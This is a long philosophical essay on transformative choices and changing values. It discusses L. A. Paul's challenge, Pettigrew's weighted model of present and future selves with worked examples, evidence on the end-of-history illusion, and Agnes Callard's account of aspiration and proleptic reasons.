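Dougherty and colleagues give the most direct reply to Paul's third premise. In their example, Mary reads about a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" (sometimes called the mystery box in later discussions). Customers go in for an experience so rare that almost none of them has had it before. Thousands have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that it would be worth her while, so it would be rational for her to go in.

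People rely on such evidence all the time. Most have never been tortured, but they know enough about torture to turn down a few dollars to undergo it. Mixed evidence can also be useful. If half of the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each outcome a probability of 0.5. If she assigns the pleasure a utility of 3 and the nausea a utility of −2, trying the fruit has an expected utility of 0.5.

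In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that Mary could rationally rely on testimony in these cases. She objected that people disagree widely about many transformative experiences, including parenthood, so their testimony is a poor guide. Dougherty and colleagues accept this but call it an ordinary problem. They borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger reaches into a bag and pulls out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, although everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

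I think they are right about the third premise. Not knowing what an experience is like does not by itself prevent a person from estimating its value. Prospective parents may still have evidence too confused to act on, but whether they can imagine the experience does not affect how confused it is.

### Whether the value is her own

Paul's second objection concerns authenticity. She thinks that a person choosing what sort of life to live should assign the values herself. Paul (2019) says that telling a woman she'll be happier as a mother doesn't let her know what being a mother will be like. If the woman relies on this testimony, she seems to be using a value somebody else assigned.

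Dougherty and colleagues reply that Paul conflates two ways of deciding in the first person, imagining oneself in each outcome and aiming to satisfy one's own preferences. Only the second seems necessary for an authentic choice, and testimony can help with it. A diner who orders what a friend with similar tastes recommends is still trying to satisfy her own tastes. Paul's stricter view would also count against Sally's original wish for a child. If a preference is authentic only when a person can imagine what she prefers, that wish was never authentic, so the statistics did not override an authentic preference.

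The Mystery Closet, however, leaves out the change in preferences. Suppose everyone who enters a second closet next to it comes out delighted, but no longer cares about the friends waiting outside. Mary, who loves her friends, can be almost certain that she would be glad to have gone in. She still has a good reason to stay out, because the customers who recommend it have lost the concern that makes her hesitate. The vampires' testimony has the same defect. They may be completely right about how she would feel afterwards, but that does not show what becoming a vampire is worth by any standard she accepts now.

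Testimony can therefore supply a value that a person may use as her own when she and the witness share a standard. A woman thinking about having a child can ask parents whether they are lonelier than they were, or whether they still find time to paint, if these things already matter to her. If they tell her that nothing else matters once the baby arrives, that is evidence of what she may come to value, but she would need a further reason to let it count now. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) ask whether people facing such choices have any preferences to decide with. If they have none on some point, they share no standard with the witnesses on that point.

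The music student's case is in between. If a friend says that symphonies console him, she knows what consolation is worth to her, so she can use his report directly. But when he says that the slow movement is the best part, she can't yet put a value on what he hears.

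## Weighing the preferences of present and future selves

If the class works, the music student will be able to say for herself what is good about the slow movement. Her future self will have values she lacks now, and she has to decide how much that self's opinion should count today. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who wants his future self's opinion to count for nothing.

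A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse her consent if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask, and says that he releases her from her promise.

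People usually think that anyone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to him. A smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes may be an exception, because addiction clouds his judgment, but the Russian's judgment is clear. Parfit argues that if the Russian's wife is still bound, she must have made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. He thinks she could sincerely believe this. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), which gives an earlier version of the argument, uses "connectedness" for the memories, intentions and character traits that link one part of a life to another. Connectedness comes in degrees, and where it is weak, people may find it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

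When people expect to gain a new value, their later selves might reasonably ask why their present selves should decide for them. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, asks whether someone thinking about having a child should consult her present, career-driven self or the family-oriented person she expects to become. She will find it hard to justify acquiring any new value if only her present self counts, but she could justify almost any change she would end up liking if only her later self does.

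### A share for every self

Richard Pettigrew had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child when he took up this question in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He knew he would miss spending time with his friends. But he had watched some of them become parents and come to prefer time with their children, and he thought his own values might change in the same way.

Pettigrew proposes that a person should give every past, present and future self a utility function and a weight, and combine them. Suppose she is considering an act *a*, and *s* is one way things might go, including how her values would develop. The combined utility of the outcome is

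$$U(a,s) = \alpha_1u_1(a,s) + \alpha_2u_2(a,s) + \dots + \alpha_nu_n(a,s)$$

where *u*ᵢ is what the outcome is worth to the self she is at time *i*, and *α*ᵢ is that self's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. She then allows for her uncertainty about how things will go:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P_a(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here *P*ₐ(*s*) is the probability she now gives to *s* if she does *a*. She should choose the act with the highest *V*.

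In Pettigrew's account, the decision-maker combines the utilities of all her selves but uses only her present probabilities. He reasons that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so a later self cannot complain if she acts on the best evidence she has now, though it could complain if she acted only on her present likes and dislikes.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her local council's conservation service. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would give her some freedom and the police almost none, so with her current values she would find police work frustrating. But people often adopt values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the work will then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

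Suppose that conservation is worth 10 to her, and would still be worth 10 in later years because the job would leave her values as they are. Police work is worth 4 to her present self and 12 to the self she would become. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, then

$$V(\text{conservation}) = 10(1-w) + 10w = 10$$

$$V(\text{police}) = 4(1-w) + 12w = 4 + 8w$$

She should join the police only if *w* is greater than 0.75. If she gives both selves equal weight, police work scores 8 and she should choose conservation, even though she would end up happier with her job in the police.

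These figures assume that her values are certain to change. If they change with probability *p*, and the value of police work otherwise stays at 4, its expected value is 4 + 8*pw*. Even if the later self gets a weight of 0.9, Aneri has to be more than 83% sure of the change before she joins.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to the weights. One simple rule would weight each self by how long it lasts. Suppose Aneri is 30, has had her present values since she was 18, and expects to live to 80. If she joins the police, her new values will last for 50 of the 62 years between 18 and 80 and get a weight of about 0.81, so she should join. If she were 40, they would last for only 40 of the 62 years and get about 0.65, so she should not.

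This rule counts past preferences as well as future ones, which causes a problem in another of Pettigrew's cases. Blandine wanted to play in a band for years, but she has recently lost all interest and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. If her years of wanting to be a musician count in full, the rule could require her to join the band. This seems wrong, so perhaps she should give little weight to values she has abandoned. But the Russian's wife would object to a general rule of that kind, since she thinks her husband's abandoned ideals still matter.

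Parfit's idea of connectedness suggests another rule, that a later self should count for less the less it has in common with the present one. Suppose Aneri is 30 again and discounts each year with her new values in this way. She should join the police only if each of those years counts for more than 72% of a year with her present values. The rule therefore makes deeper changes harder to justify. The Russian applies an extreme version by giving his later self no weight.

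Each of these rules has some appeal, and Aneri can get either answer depending on which one she chooses. Her choice of rule may also reflect her present values. After some years in the police, she might think that a sensible person defers to her later, more settled self, but as a conservation officer she might find that idea servile.

### Units and descriptions

The calculation also puts 10, 4 and 12 on a single scale, although Aneri's later preferences don't determine how they compare with her present ones. Doubling or halving all her later self's utilities would leave that self's preferences unchanged. But doubling them raises the value of police work from 12 to 24, so it needs a weight of only 0.3, while halving them lowers the value to 6, and no weight is enough.

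L. A. Paul makes this objection in a 2022 reply to Pettigrew, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew answers with what he calls the matching intervals solution, which aligns two selves' scales by finding an interval on one that equals an interval on the other. For example, Aneri might judge that the gap between a miserable year and a good one would be as wide for her in the police as it is now, even if different things would make the year good. This is reasonable for someone whose emotional life will stay much the same, but less helpful if the change affects how deeply they feel things, as people often say parenthood does.

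Another difficulty, which Pettigrew himself raises, is that his theory's advice can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Suppose police work is worth 14 to Aneri's later self if it does some good and −6 if it does not. As a loyal officer, she will put the chance that it does good at 90%, so she will value the job at 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 6 = 12. Today she puts the chance at 50%. If she lists "joining the police" as a single outcome, her later self contributes 12. If she lists the two outcomes separately and applies her present probabilities, her later self contributes 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 6 = 4, and she should not join, no matter how much weight that self has.

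Pettigrew replies that people should combine their utilities at one privileged level of description. In this example, the finer description seems better because it keeps what the later self cares about and drops her overconfidence. But people rarely know how finely they must describe a life to separate values from overconfidence.

### Treating oneself as a committee

In a blog post about his book, Pettigrew says he should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as other people. A chairman can give each committee member a fair share of the decision without expecting to become any of them, but a woman deciding whether to have a child expects to be the mother.

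Pettigrew can reply that he takes only the arithmetic from group decisions. Aneri can give her later selves far more weight than she would give a stranger, because they will be her. This seems a fair answer to the charge that his theory is too impersonal. Still, the music student does more than give weight to a future music lover's preferences. She works at becoming that person, and she thinks the music lover will be right about something she is missing. A weighted average cannot represent this, because it treats a self who values a concert at 1 and a self who values it at 10 as having different tastes, with neither mistaken.

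### Bykvist and Briggs

Other philosophers have tried to say which preferences matter without averaging over every self a person might become. Pettigrew says that Krister Bykvist's 2006 paper "Prudence for Changing Selves" comes closest to his own project. Bykvist considers someone who knows that she will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. On his view, how she would feel about each life if she didn't lead it is irrelevant to what she should do for her own sake.

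Pettigrew's would-be novelist, Cheragh, will also prefer whichever life she turns down. The novel she has in mind meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them so far that she would think it poor and wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. On Bykvist's view, she can set those regrets aside and ask how each life would seem to her while she was leading it. If she would find life as a dissatisfied novelist fairly good and life with an unwritten novel rather empty, she should write the novel. Pettigrew's formula also leaves out what a person would think of lives she does not lead. For instance, it doesn't count what Aneri would think of the conservation job as a police officer, because if she takes that job, she will never become that officer.

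A 2015 paper by Rachael Briggs, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if things had gone differently. Among her actual preferences, the present ones have no special status. This view is attractive when a person's values will change whatever she does. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. His later preference is as actual as his present one, so he cannot dismiss it just because he doesn't share it yet. But Aneri's choice determines which preferences she will actually have, so she cannot settle it simply by consulting them.

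Both views still require comparing how good one life seems to one self with how good another life seems to another self, so neither avoids the problem of finding a common scale.

### When later approval is worth little

If Aneri comes to like the police, it may be because she has little choice. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they shift, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. A woman whose town keeps girls out of school may come to think that reading would not have suited her. Even if she is content, she may still have lost something. In the same way, Aneri might stop caring about self-direction because the police offer her so little of it, and part of the 12 would then reflect an adaptive preference.

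Elster contrasts such changes with deliberate attempts to shape one's own character, but deliberate changes can also go wrong. Suppose a pill would make Aneri love sorting buttons by size so much that she wanted nothing else. A life of sorting buttons is worth 0 to her now and would be worth 50 to her after the pill. Conservation is still worth 10, so taking the pill scores higher if her later self's weight is greater than 0.2, as it would be under nearly all the rules for setting weights. Afterwards she would approve of her decision completely, but the pill would have produced that approval whether or not sorting buttons was worth loving, so her approval is no evidence that it is.

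A person can end up in this position without taking a pill. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely come to love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She would then be sincerely glad that she hadn't waited, yet she plainly ought to wait.

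Relying on later approval causes a similar problem for policies that steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the person nudged judges that it was good for her. In a paper on their objection, Pettigrew explains that this test often seems to give the wrong answer when a nudge changes people's values, since they may approve of the nudge only because it changed their values.

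Pettigrew could give the button sorter very little weight, but he would need a reason to trust her less than a music lover. He might point to how the change came about. In one of his examples, Giang values seriousness in everything and would like to value frivolity a little more. He admires his friend Gail's balance of the two and expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. Unlike the button sorter, he sees something good in the new outlook before he acquires it. But someone who longs for contentment might also welcome the pill beforehand, so approval before and after the change is not enough. It also matters whether she has any reason, apart from wanting to be content, to think that the new life deserves her love.

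### The end of history illusion

To apply any of these theories, people have to foresee how their values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. The psychologists surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a French television show.

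In the study on values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the rest predicted their ratings ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the changes predicted by people of each age with those remembered by people ten years older. For example, they compared 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. On average, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older people, but it was still present among those over 50.

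In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some named their favourite band and said how much they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80.

Critics soon pointed out that memory is a poor substitute for following people over time. In January 2013 The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, faulted the researchers for not checking how much the predictors later changed. The researchers did have a partial check for personality, from a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a measure where a higher score means less change, the Americans' actual change scored 0.52, the change participants remembered scored 0.51, and the change they predicted scored 0.65. This suggests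 that participants remembered fairly accurately how much they had changed but underestimated how much they would change. The researchers made no such comparison for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, explained by the journalist David Berreby, that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose a woman rates security at 5 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7. Her best guess is 5, which the researchers would record as no predicted change, although she is sure she will change by 2 points. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out by asking 1,163 other people directly how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten. They again found that people expected less change than those ten years older reported. This answers much of Ellenberg's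 objection, but the question was about change in general, not values.

In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used data on 2,390 American adults who had predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years and then rated them again about nine years later. About 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion does not describe most people.

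Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from the same survey and came to the opposite conclusion, because the average size of the predicted changes was smaller than that of the actual changes. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*. They found the same pattern in their own sample, with a predicted change of 0.82 points and an actual change of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 10, but argued that direction matters too, and that people in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect too much improvement. The two findings are compatible, since a man who expects his life satisfaction to rise by one point and sees it fall by two has underestimated the size of the change and been too hopeful about its direction.

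The illusion may also vary between cultures. According to *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less in the future than they remembered them changing in the past, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

For values, the evidence that people expect too little change still depends on comparing predictions with memories. If Aneri also expects too little change, she will be biased towards conservation. Suppose her later self has a weight of 0.9 and there is a 90% chance that police work would change her values. Joining the police is then worth about 10.5, slightly more than conservation. If she puts the chance at only 60%, she will calculate a value of about 8.3 and decide against joining.

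## Callard's account of aspiration, 2016 to 2018

In Pettigrew's theory, Aneri settles everything with one choice today, so she has to forecast her values decades ahead. Agnes Callard thinks people rarely acquire values through a single choice. In *Aspiration*, she describes how people work over a long period to learn what something is worth by pursuing it, changing course as they learn.

### One step in a longer process

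*Aspiration summary* (thiagovscoelho, 2023), a blogger's guide to Callard's book, says she finds three stages in the usual picture of a life-changing choice. A person weighs her options from a distance, commits to one, and then goes through the change. Ullmann-Margalit and Paul doubted that anyone could do the weighing rationally, but they kept the rest of the picture. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that they still assume a single decision to be changed, after which the change happens by itself. Callard thinks this makes people look too ignorant at the first stage and too passive at the last.

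The picture fits parents badly, though it fits vampires well, since a single bite completes their change. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes how people considering having children imagine and fantasize about it, try to learn what it involves, and watch other people's children with their own future in mind. They go on becoming parents for years after the birth.

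Callard accepts that people have moments when they decide to "go for it", such as when they board the ship, throw away the contraceptive pills, accept the place at graduate school or propose marriage. But she thinks that such a moment comes in the middle of the process. Family, friends and teachers introduced the person to the value earlier, perhaps when she was too young to choose. After accepting a place at graduate school, a student may still ask herself every winter whether to go on, though leaving would mean giving up more each year. Some aspirants never have such a moment. A woman may notice that she has been trying for some time to be more loving and less spiteful towards someone.

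Without a single decision to assess, it is harder to see how anyone could tell whether an aspirant is being reasonable. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage in which Callard appears to answer this by saying that at some point it becomes fitting for another person to tell the aspirant to try harder or to give up. People who know both the aspirant and the field can judge from her work so far whether she is likely to succeed. A music teacher could say little about a student in the first week but might have a fair idea by the tenth. Others can therefore assess the aspirant repeatedly, with a little more evidence each time.

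Callard also rejects Paul's suggestion that people might choose a new life for the sake of discovery. Declining to change can transform a person too, so staying the same may not be an option. More importantly, someone who wants to be a mother doesn't want just any new life.

Decision theorists can object that the music student would satisfy her present desires better by taking psychology. As Hartman (2019) explains in a review for The Philosophical Quarterly, Callard replies that if people regularly fall short of a norm in some area of life, we may have misunderstood which norms apply there. This is a reason to consider her theory, but little reason to accept it, since people also regularly misjudge probabilities and nobody concludes from this that the laws of probability are wrong.

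Callard's account works best for pursuits a person can give up. She says that people can reverse transformative decisions, though this gets harder over time. That is true of graduate school but hardly of having a child. A woman who throws away the pills may be doing something she cannot undo. Callard accepts that at such moments a person must judge whether a sacrifice is worthwhile before she fully understands what it is for. She thinks this calls for a special kind of reason.

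### A reason with two sides

Callard finds a puzzle in a music teacher's complaint that half her class has come for the wrong reason. Students who already love music for its own sake don't need a music appreciation class, and those who do need it seem unable to take it for the right reason. Callard resolves the puzzle with the good student, who wants a grade and a piece of chocolate but uses these rewards to get closer to the music.

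Callard says that this student acts on a proleptic reason, a term that comes from a Greek word for anticipation. In the definition that thiagovscoelho quotes, a proleptic reason is "an acknowledgedly immature variant of a standard reason". A music lover's standard reason for listening is that the music is worth hearing. The student has an immature version of that reason and knows it. She uses the chocolate in place of a better reason whose force she cannot yet feel. If she told someone she was staying for the chocolate, she would add that it is a poor reason to sit through a symphony.

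Her reason has two sides. One is what appeals to her now, such as the grade, the chocolate, or the friend she has promised to meet at the concert hall. The other is the value of the music, which she will see fully only if she succeeds.

Callard denies that these are two separate reasons that happen to favour the same action. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, she contrasts the student with someone who goes to the store to get milk and for the exercise. If a neighbour brings that person some milk, she still has a reason to take the walk. The student's case is different:

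- If she said she was listening only because music is valuable, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have.
- If she said she was listening only for the grade, she would sound like the classmate who would gladly skip the music.
- If she simply added the two reasons together, she would sound like a music lover who is, oddly, taking a class in music appreciation.

The promised chocolate shows how the two sides depend on each other. By itself, the chocolate gives the listener a reason only to eat it, which she could do at home. It keeps her in the concert hall only because she has made it a reward for listening, and she did that because of what she hopes to find in the music. That hope is still too weak to keep her there for the whole slow movement without the chocolate. The child in MacIntyre's chess example has only the near side when she starts.

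Katsafanas objects that ordinary reasons also combine in ways that are more complicated than addition.

### Seven familiar reasons

Most of the student's motives are familiar, such as vague hopes, advice, tricks she plays on herself and competition with her classmates. Callard considers seven such kinds of reason and asks whether any could justify a pursuit that takes years and changes what a person values. thiagovscoelho goes through Callard's arguments one by one.

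A student might have only a vague reason to study music, such as that it will enrich her life. Callard thinks this idea is too vague to support years of effort. Someone who vaguely wants fresh air can simply go outside, but an aspirant knows that her idea is too vague and treats making it more precise as part of her task. Callard says that this makes her reason proleptic.

Testimonial reasons come from people the student trusts. But she wants to hear for herself what they hear, so she expects to rely on their word less and less. Callard compares her to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces a helper's support with her own balance.

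The student also gives herself reasons of self-management when she pinches herself or promises herself a treat. People mostly use such devices to make themselves do something on a particular occasion. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the bedroom wants to get up on time tomorrow, and doesn't need to change her values to do so. The student, by contrast, uses these devices as part of a long effort to become someone who won't need them. They help her carry out that effort, but they can't explain why she thinks it is worth making.

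Competition can also motivate her. An accomplished violinist may enter a contest to show how good she is, with a clear idea of what good playing involves. A student who tries to write a better essay on Beethoven than her rival may be competing in order to become a good listener, though she can't yet say what a good listener hears. Callard counts only the second kind of competitiveness as proleptic.

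Pretence looks like a stronger candidate, because people sometimes grow into a part they are playing. Thomason imagines pretending to feel relaxed in a yoga class until she eventually does. Callard answers that pretending differs from trying. Someone who pretends to love music wants to pass for a music lover, while an aspirant is trying to notice what music lovers notice. Thomason accepts the distinction but doubts that a beginner can always tell which she is doing.

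The student may also want to want music, which is a second-order desire, or a desire about her own desires. If she wants this only to get a good grade or to seem cultured, she has no reason to go further than the grade or the reputation requires. But if she wants to love music for its own sake, she wants something she doesn't yet fully understand, and Callard again calls her reason proleptic.

The last and most promising candidate is what Callard calls approximating reasons. Perhaps the student never has to leap from old values to new ones, because each stage is so close to the next. She comes for the words of the songs, begins to like the tunes, and then notices the harmony. Callard compares these reasons to a spectrum in which nobody can say where one colour ends and the next begins. But red and blue are still different colours, and if the student's stages are similarly distinct, she has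 a reason for each stage but none for the whole process. She is then like someone who goes for the exercise and stays for the movie, or the chess child, who comes for the candy and stays for the chess. The stages might instead be glimpses of one thing slowly coming into focus, as in Brewer's account of philosophy and friendship. The student would then have a single reason throughout, but Callard says it is a proleptic one.

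Callard treats each familiar kind of reason in nearly the same way. She divides it into a version that cannot justify the pursuit and a version that can, and counts the second as proleptic, so no rival explanation could succeed on her terms. She does establish that the familiar reasons are not enough for an aspirant unless she also knows that her grasp of the value is immature and wants to improve it. It remains open whether this addition creates a new kind of reason or only describes an ordinary one held by a person who knows her limits.

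### The answer to Williams

Bernard Williams held that all reasons are internal, so the student has a reason to pursue music only if sound deliberation could lead her from her present motivations to that pursuit. In her 2016 paper, Callard argues that proleptic reasons are not internal, because people who are learning to value something new are not satisfying values they already have, and so could not have worked out their reason by deliberating from their present desires.

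A defender of Williams will say that the student has a relevant desire, her faint liking for music. Callard replies, in another passage that Katsafanas quotes, that a desire by itself explains only why a person tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to deepen it. If the student has a mild wish to hear something pleasant, she can satisfy it by turning on the radio. The wish gives her no reason to sit through Bruckner's music until she wants more of it.

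Proleptic reasons also differ from external reasons as Williams understood them. He objected that an external reason could not by itself explain anyone's action. The near side of a proleptic reason can help explain what the student does, because it appeals to something she cares about now. Since a proleptic reason requires this present concern, Callard's account gives little support to the claim by Owen Wingrave's family that he has a reason to enlist. Owen has no partial grasp of the value of military life that he wants to improve, so he has no proleptic reason to enlist.

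Callard seems to disagree with Williams about the last step of his argument, where he assumes that a person can rationally reach a new motivation only by deliberating from her old ones. Callard thinks she can also reach it by learning. The student responds to reasons all year, but by spring she is responding to things in the music that she could not have found in October by thinking about what she already wanted.

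Williams could reply that his broad notion of deliberation already allows for much of this. He could count the student's partial grasp, and her wish to improve it, among her present motivations. She would then have an internal reason to attend next week's class, which seems right. An internal reason for the whole pursuit is harder to find, because she does not yet have access to what would make the years of study worthwhile. Williams might stretch "deliberation" to include the listening itself, but then her present motivations would hardly limit what she could have reason to do, which would greatly weaken his claim.

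### Which self sets the standard

Galen Strawson's dilemma raises the same problem about authorship. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, the person seems to have acquired it by accident. Before giving her own answer, Callard considers two ways people might be thought to create themselves.

They might do it by approving or disapproving of what they find in themselves. Suppose a woman values friendship, independence and her appearance, and wonders whether her appearance is worth valuing. If she consults all three values, she assumes part of the answer. If she asks what someone who valued only friendship and independence should think, she learns something about a different person. She can still ask whether her values fit together, and may conclude that someone so committed to independence ought to care less about her looks. But this changes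 only her opinion of what she should value, and she may go on caring about her looks as much as before.

She might then work on herself, which is self-cultivation. The philosopher Jean Hampton describes an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, then worked in computers, took an MBA and made a lot of money on Wall Street. One day he realized that he might die without having gone to clown school, and he quit to go. Hampton presents him as the author of his own life. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn, since he already knew what he wanted and only needed to resist other people's expectations. The story leaves out the time when he first came to see value in clowning.

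Joseph Raz compares taking up a goal to making a promise. A father who promises his son fireworks may have a duty to provide them, even if the promise was unwise, and past commitments likewise give people reasons later. Callard asks why the father made the promise. If he had a reason, it came from values he held earlier, which need explaining in turn; otherwise, the promise was arbitrary.

Callard thinks an earlier self often has the authority to bind a later one. A man who resolves to quit smoking is thinking clearly, and he knows that a craving may cloud his judgment tomorrow. The music student has no such advantage over the person she hopes to become, because she knows less about music than that person would.

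Callard therefore reverses the relation, so that the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. She compares this to a dispute in ethics. One kind of Kantian thinks an action is good because of the intention behind it. An Aristotelian may think an intention is good because it comes from a character that leads to good actions. They agree that good intentions and good actions are connected but disagree about which depends on which. Callard likewise agrees with Raz that something must connect the earlier and later selves. The change is not random, because the music lover sets the standard for the student's efforts. The music lover's values can still be new, because they do not follow from the student's.

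Suppose the student writes in November that nothing happens in the slow movement. By June she can hear the harmony shifting and can say what she missed. Her November efforts were good to the extent that they led towards what she hears in June, which doesn't fulfil a promise she made in November.

Callard separates the causes of a student's actions from the standard for judging them. The student's present desires and daydreams cause what she does in the usual way, and her later self matters only to whether she succeeds. This is Callard's reply to the worry that nobody can take guidance from a person who does not exist yet, and to Nietzsche, who mocked self-creation as an attempt to pull oneself out of a swamp by one's own hair. The reply seems good, since a translator's first draft can also fall short of a faithful version that nobody has written.

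Philosophers often compare a person to a boat that the crew must rebuild at sea, because nobody can step outside all her values to repair them. Callard accepts the comparison but denies that the crew must keep the original design. They could turn a rowboat into a trireme without reaching land. Such a change can begin by chance. A man who happens to be in Osaka, surrounded by superb food, may start to take an interest in it, but chance does not explain the years he then spends learning to cook and taste.

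A later self isn't right just because she comes later, though. Parfit's young Russian expected his later self to be corrupt, and the woman who takes the button-sorting pill will completely approve of having taken it. Callard has to say that the later self understands something that really is valuable, which helps explain why she denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster. But then the value of music could be the standard for both selves, and the later one would be a better judge of it. That would still answer Strawson, since the student can respond to a value she only partly grasps, but it would not help her check, in her first month, whether what she is learning to love really is valuable.

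### When values conflict

People's existing values often make them resist new ones. Some people are proud of their indifference to art because they connect it with being straightforward and unpretentious. Others call themselves child-free and value the freedom to work, travel or look after their friendships. To come to value art or parenthood, they would have to give up something they know for something that may not be good. Alcibiades is in this position, torn between honour and Socrates.

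Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, a person wants two things but happens to be unable to have both, such as a concert and a film on the same evening. If the concert is sold out, she goes to the film. In an intrinsic conflict, her desires oppose each other directly. Callard adapts an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a wife is about to post a letter for her husband. She loves him and knows that unposted letters upset him, but she is also bitter about his many small cruelties and thinks of dropping the letter in a garbage can. She acts on her love and reaches for the mailbox, but it is locked. She does not then throw the letter away as her second choice.

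Scheffler's account of valuing, which Callard adopts, helps explain this. Someone who values a thing also sees her feelings about it as warranted. When the wife sees her husband with love, her spite seems unwarranted, and when she sees him with spite, her love seems foolish. She can feel some of each at once, but she cannot find a neutral position from which to compare them. A parent forced to choose between two children has a different problem, because she clearly sees the value of both.

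Frankfurt thought that a divided person could settle such a conflict by deciding which desire to identify with. An addict who hates his craving, for example, can refuse to count it as truly his own. Callard objects that at any given moment the wife is already on one side and trying to silence the other. A decision wouldn't end the conflict either, because, as Hartman summarizes the point, endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger. The wife may side wholeheartedly with love one day and find her bitterness just as strong the next.

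Callard thinks people resolve these conflicts slowly, by aspiring. The wife can dwell on good memories, avoid reminders of old quarrels, and try to see more of what she loves in her husband. If she only forced herself to post his letters, she would be acting as love requires but doing nothing to end the conflict. Similarly, a student who gets through each concert by willpower may never come to hear more in the music.

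This describes how a conflict might end, but it doesn't explain which side ought to win. Callard suggests that the wife may feel she can keep her self-respect only by withholding affection from a man who treats her badly. If so, perhaps she should work on loving him less. Callard also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he has a duty to turn in a runaway slave but feels inclined to protect him. Huck should give up the view he reasons from and trust the inclination he thinks is wrong. Wolfson notes that Callard admits she has not explained how people come to take one side of an intrinsic conflict. He argues, rightly it seems, that without such an explanation she has not shown that aspiring resolves the conflict. Frankfurt's account does not supply the explanation either, since people can identify with the wrong desire as firmly as with the right one.

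### Grief for a child one never had

Callard and Paul disagree about grief over infertility, which can end a woman's aspiration to be a mother against her will. On Paul's view, a woman who learns that she is infertile cannot know what she has lost, so her grief is not rational if it rests on an imagined experience. Callard argues in the last chapter of her book that such grief can be rational. Hartman reports that Callard uses this as a further argument for aspiration, because decision theorists such as Paul cannot make sense of the grief. Callard also thinks that people who deny that self-transformation can be rational may fail to give grieving people the understanding and respect they deserve.

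Callard's account of becoming a parent helps explain what the woman could be grieving for. She may have spent years imagining a child, looking after other people's children with her own in mind, and arranging her life around the prospect. On this view, she was already some way towards being a mother and partly grasped what is good about it. She has lost that project, along with the chance to understand the rest. She can grieve for this without knowing what motherhood would have felt like, just as a medical student who has to leave in her second year can grieve without knowing what it feels like to be a surgeon. The account also fits a man who has never given children much thought and whom nobody would call irrational for not grieving at the same diagnosis.

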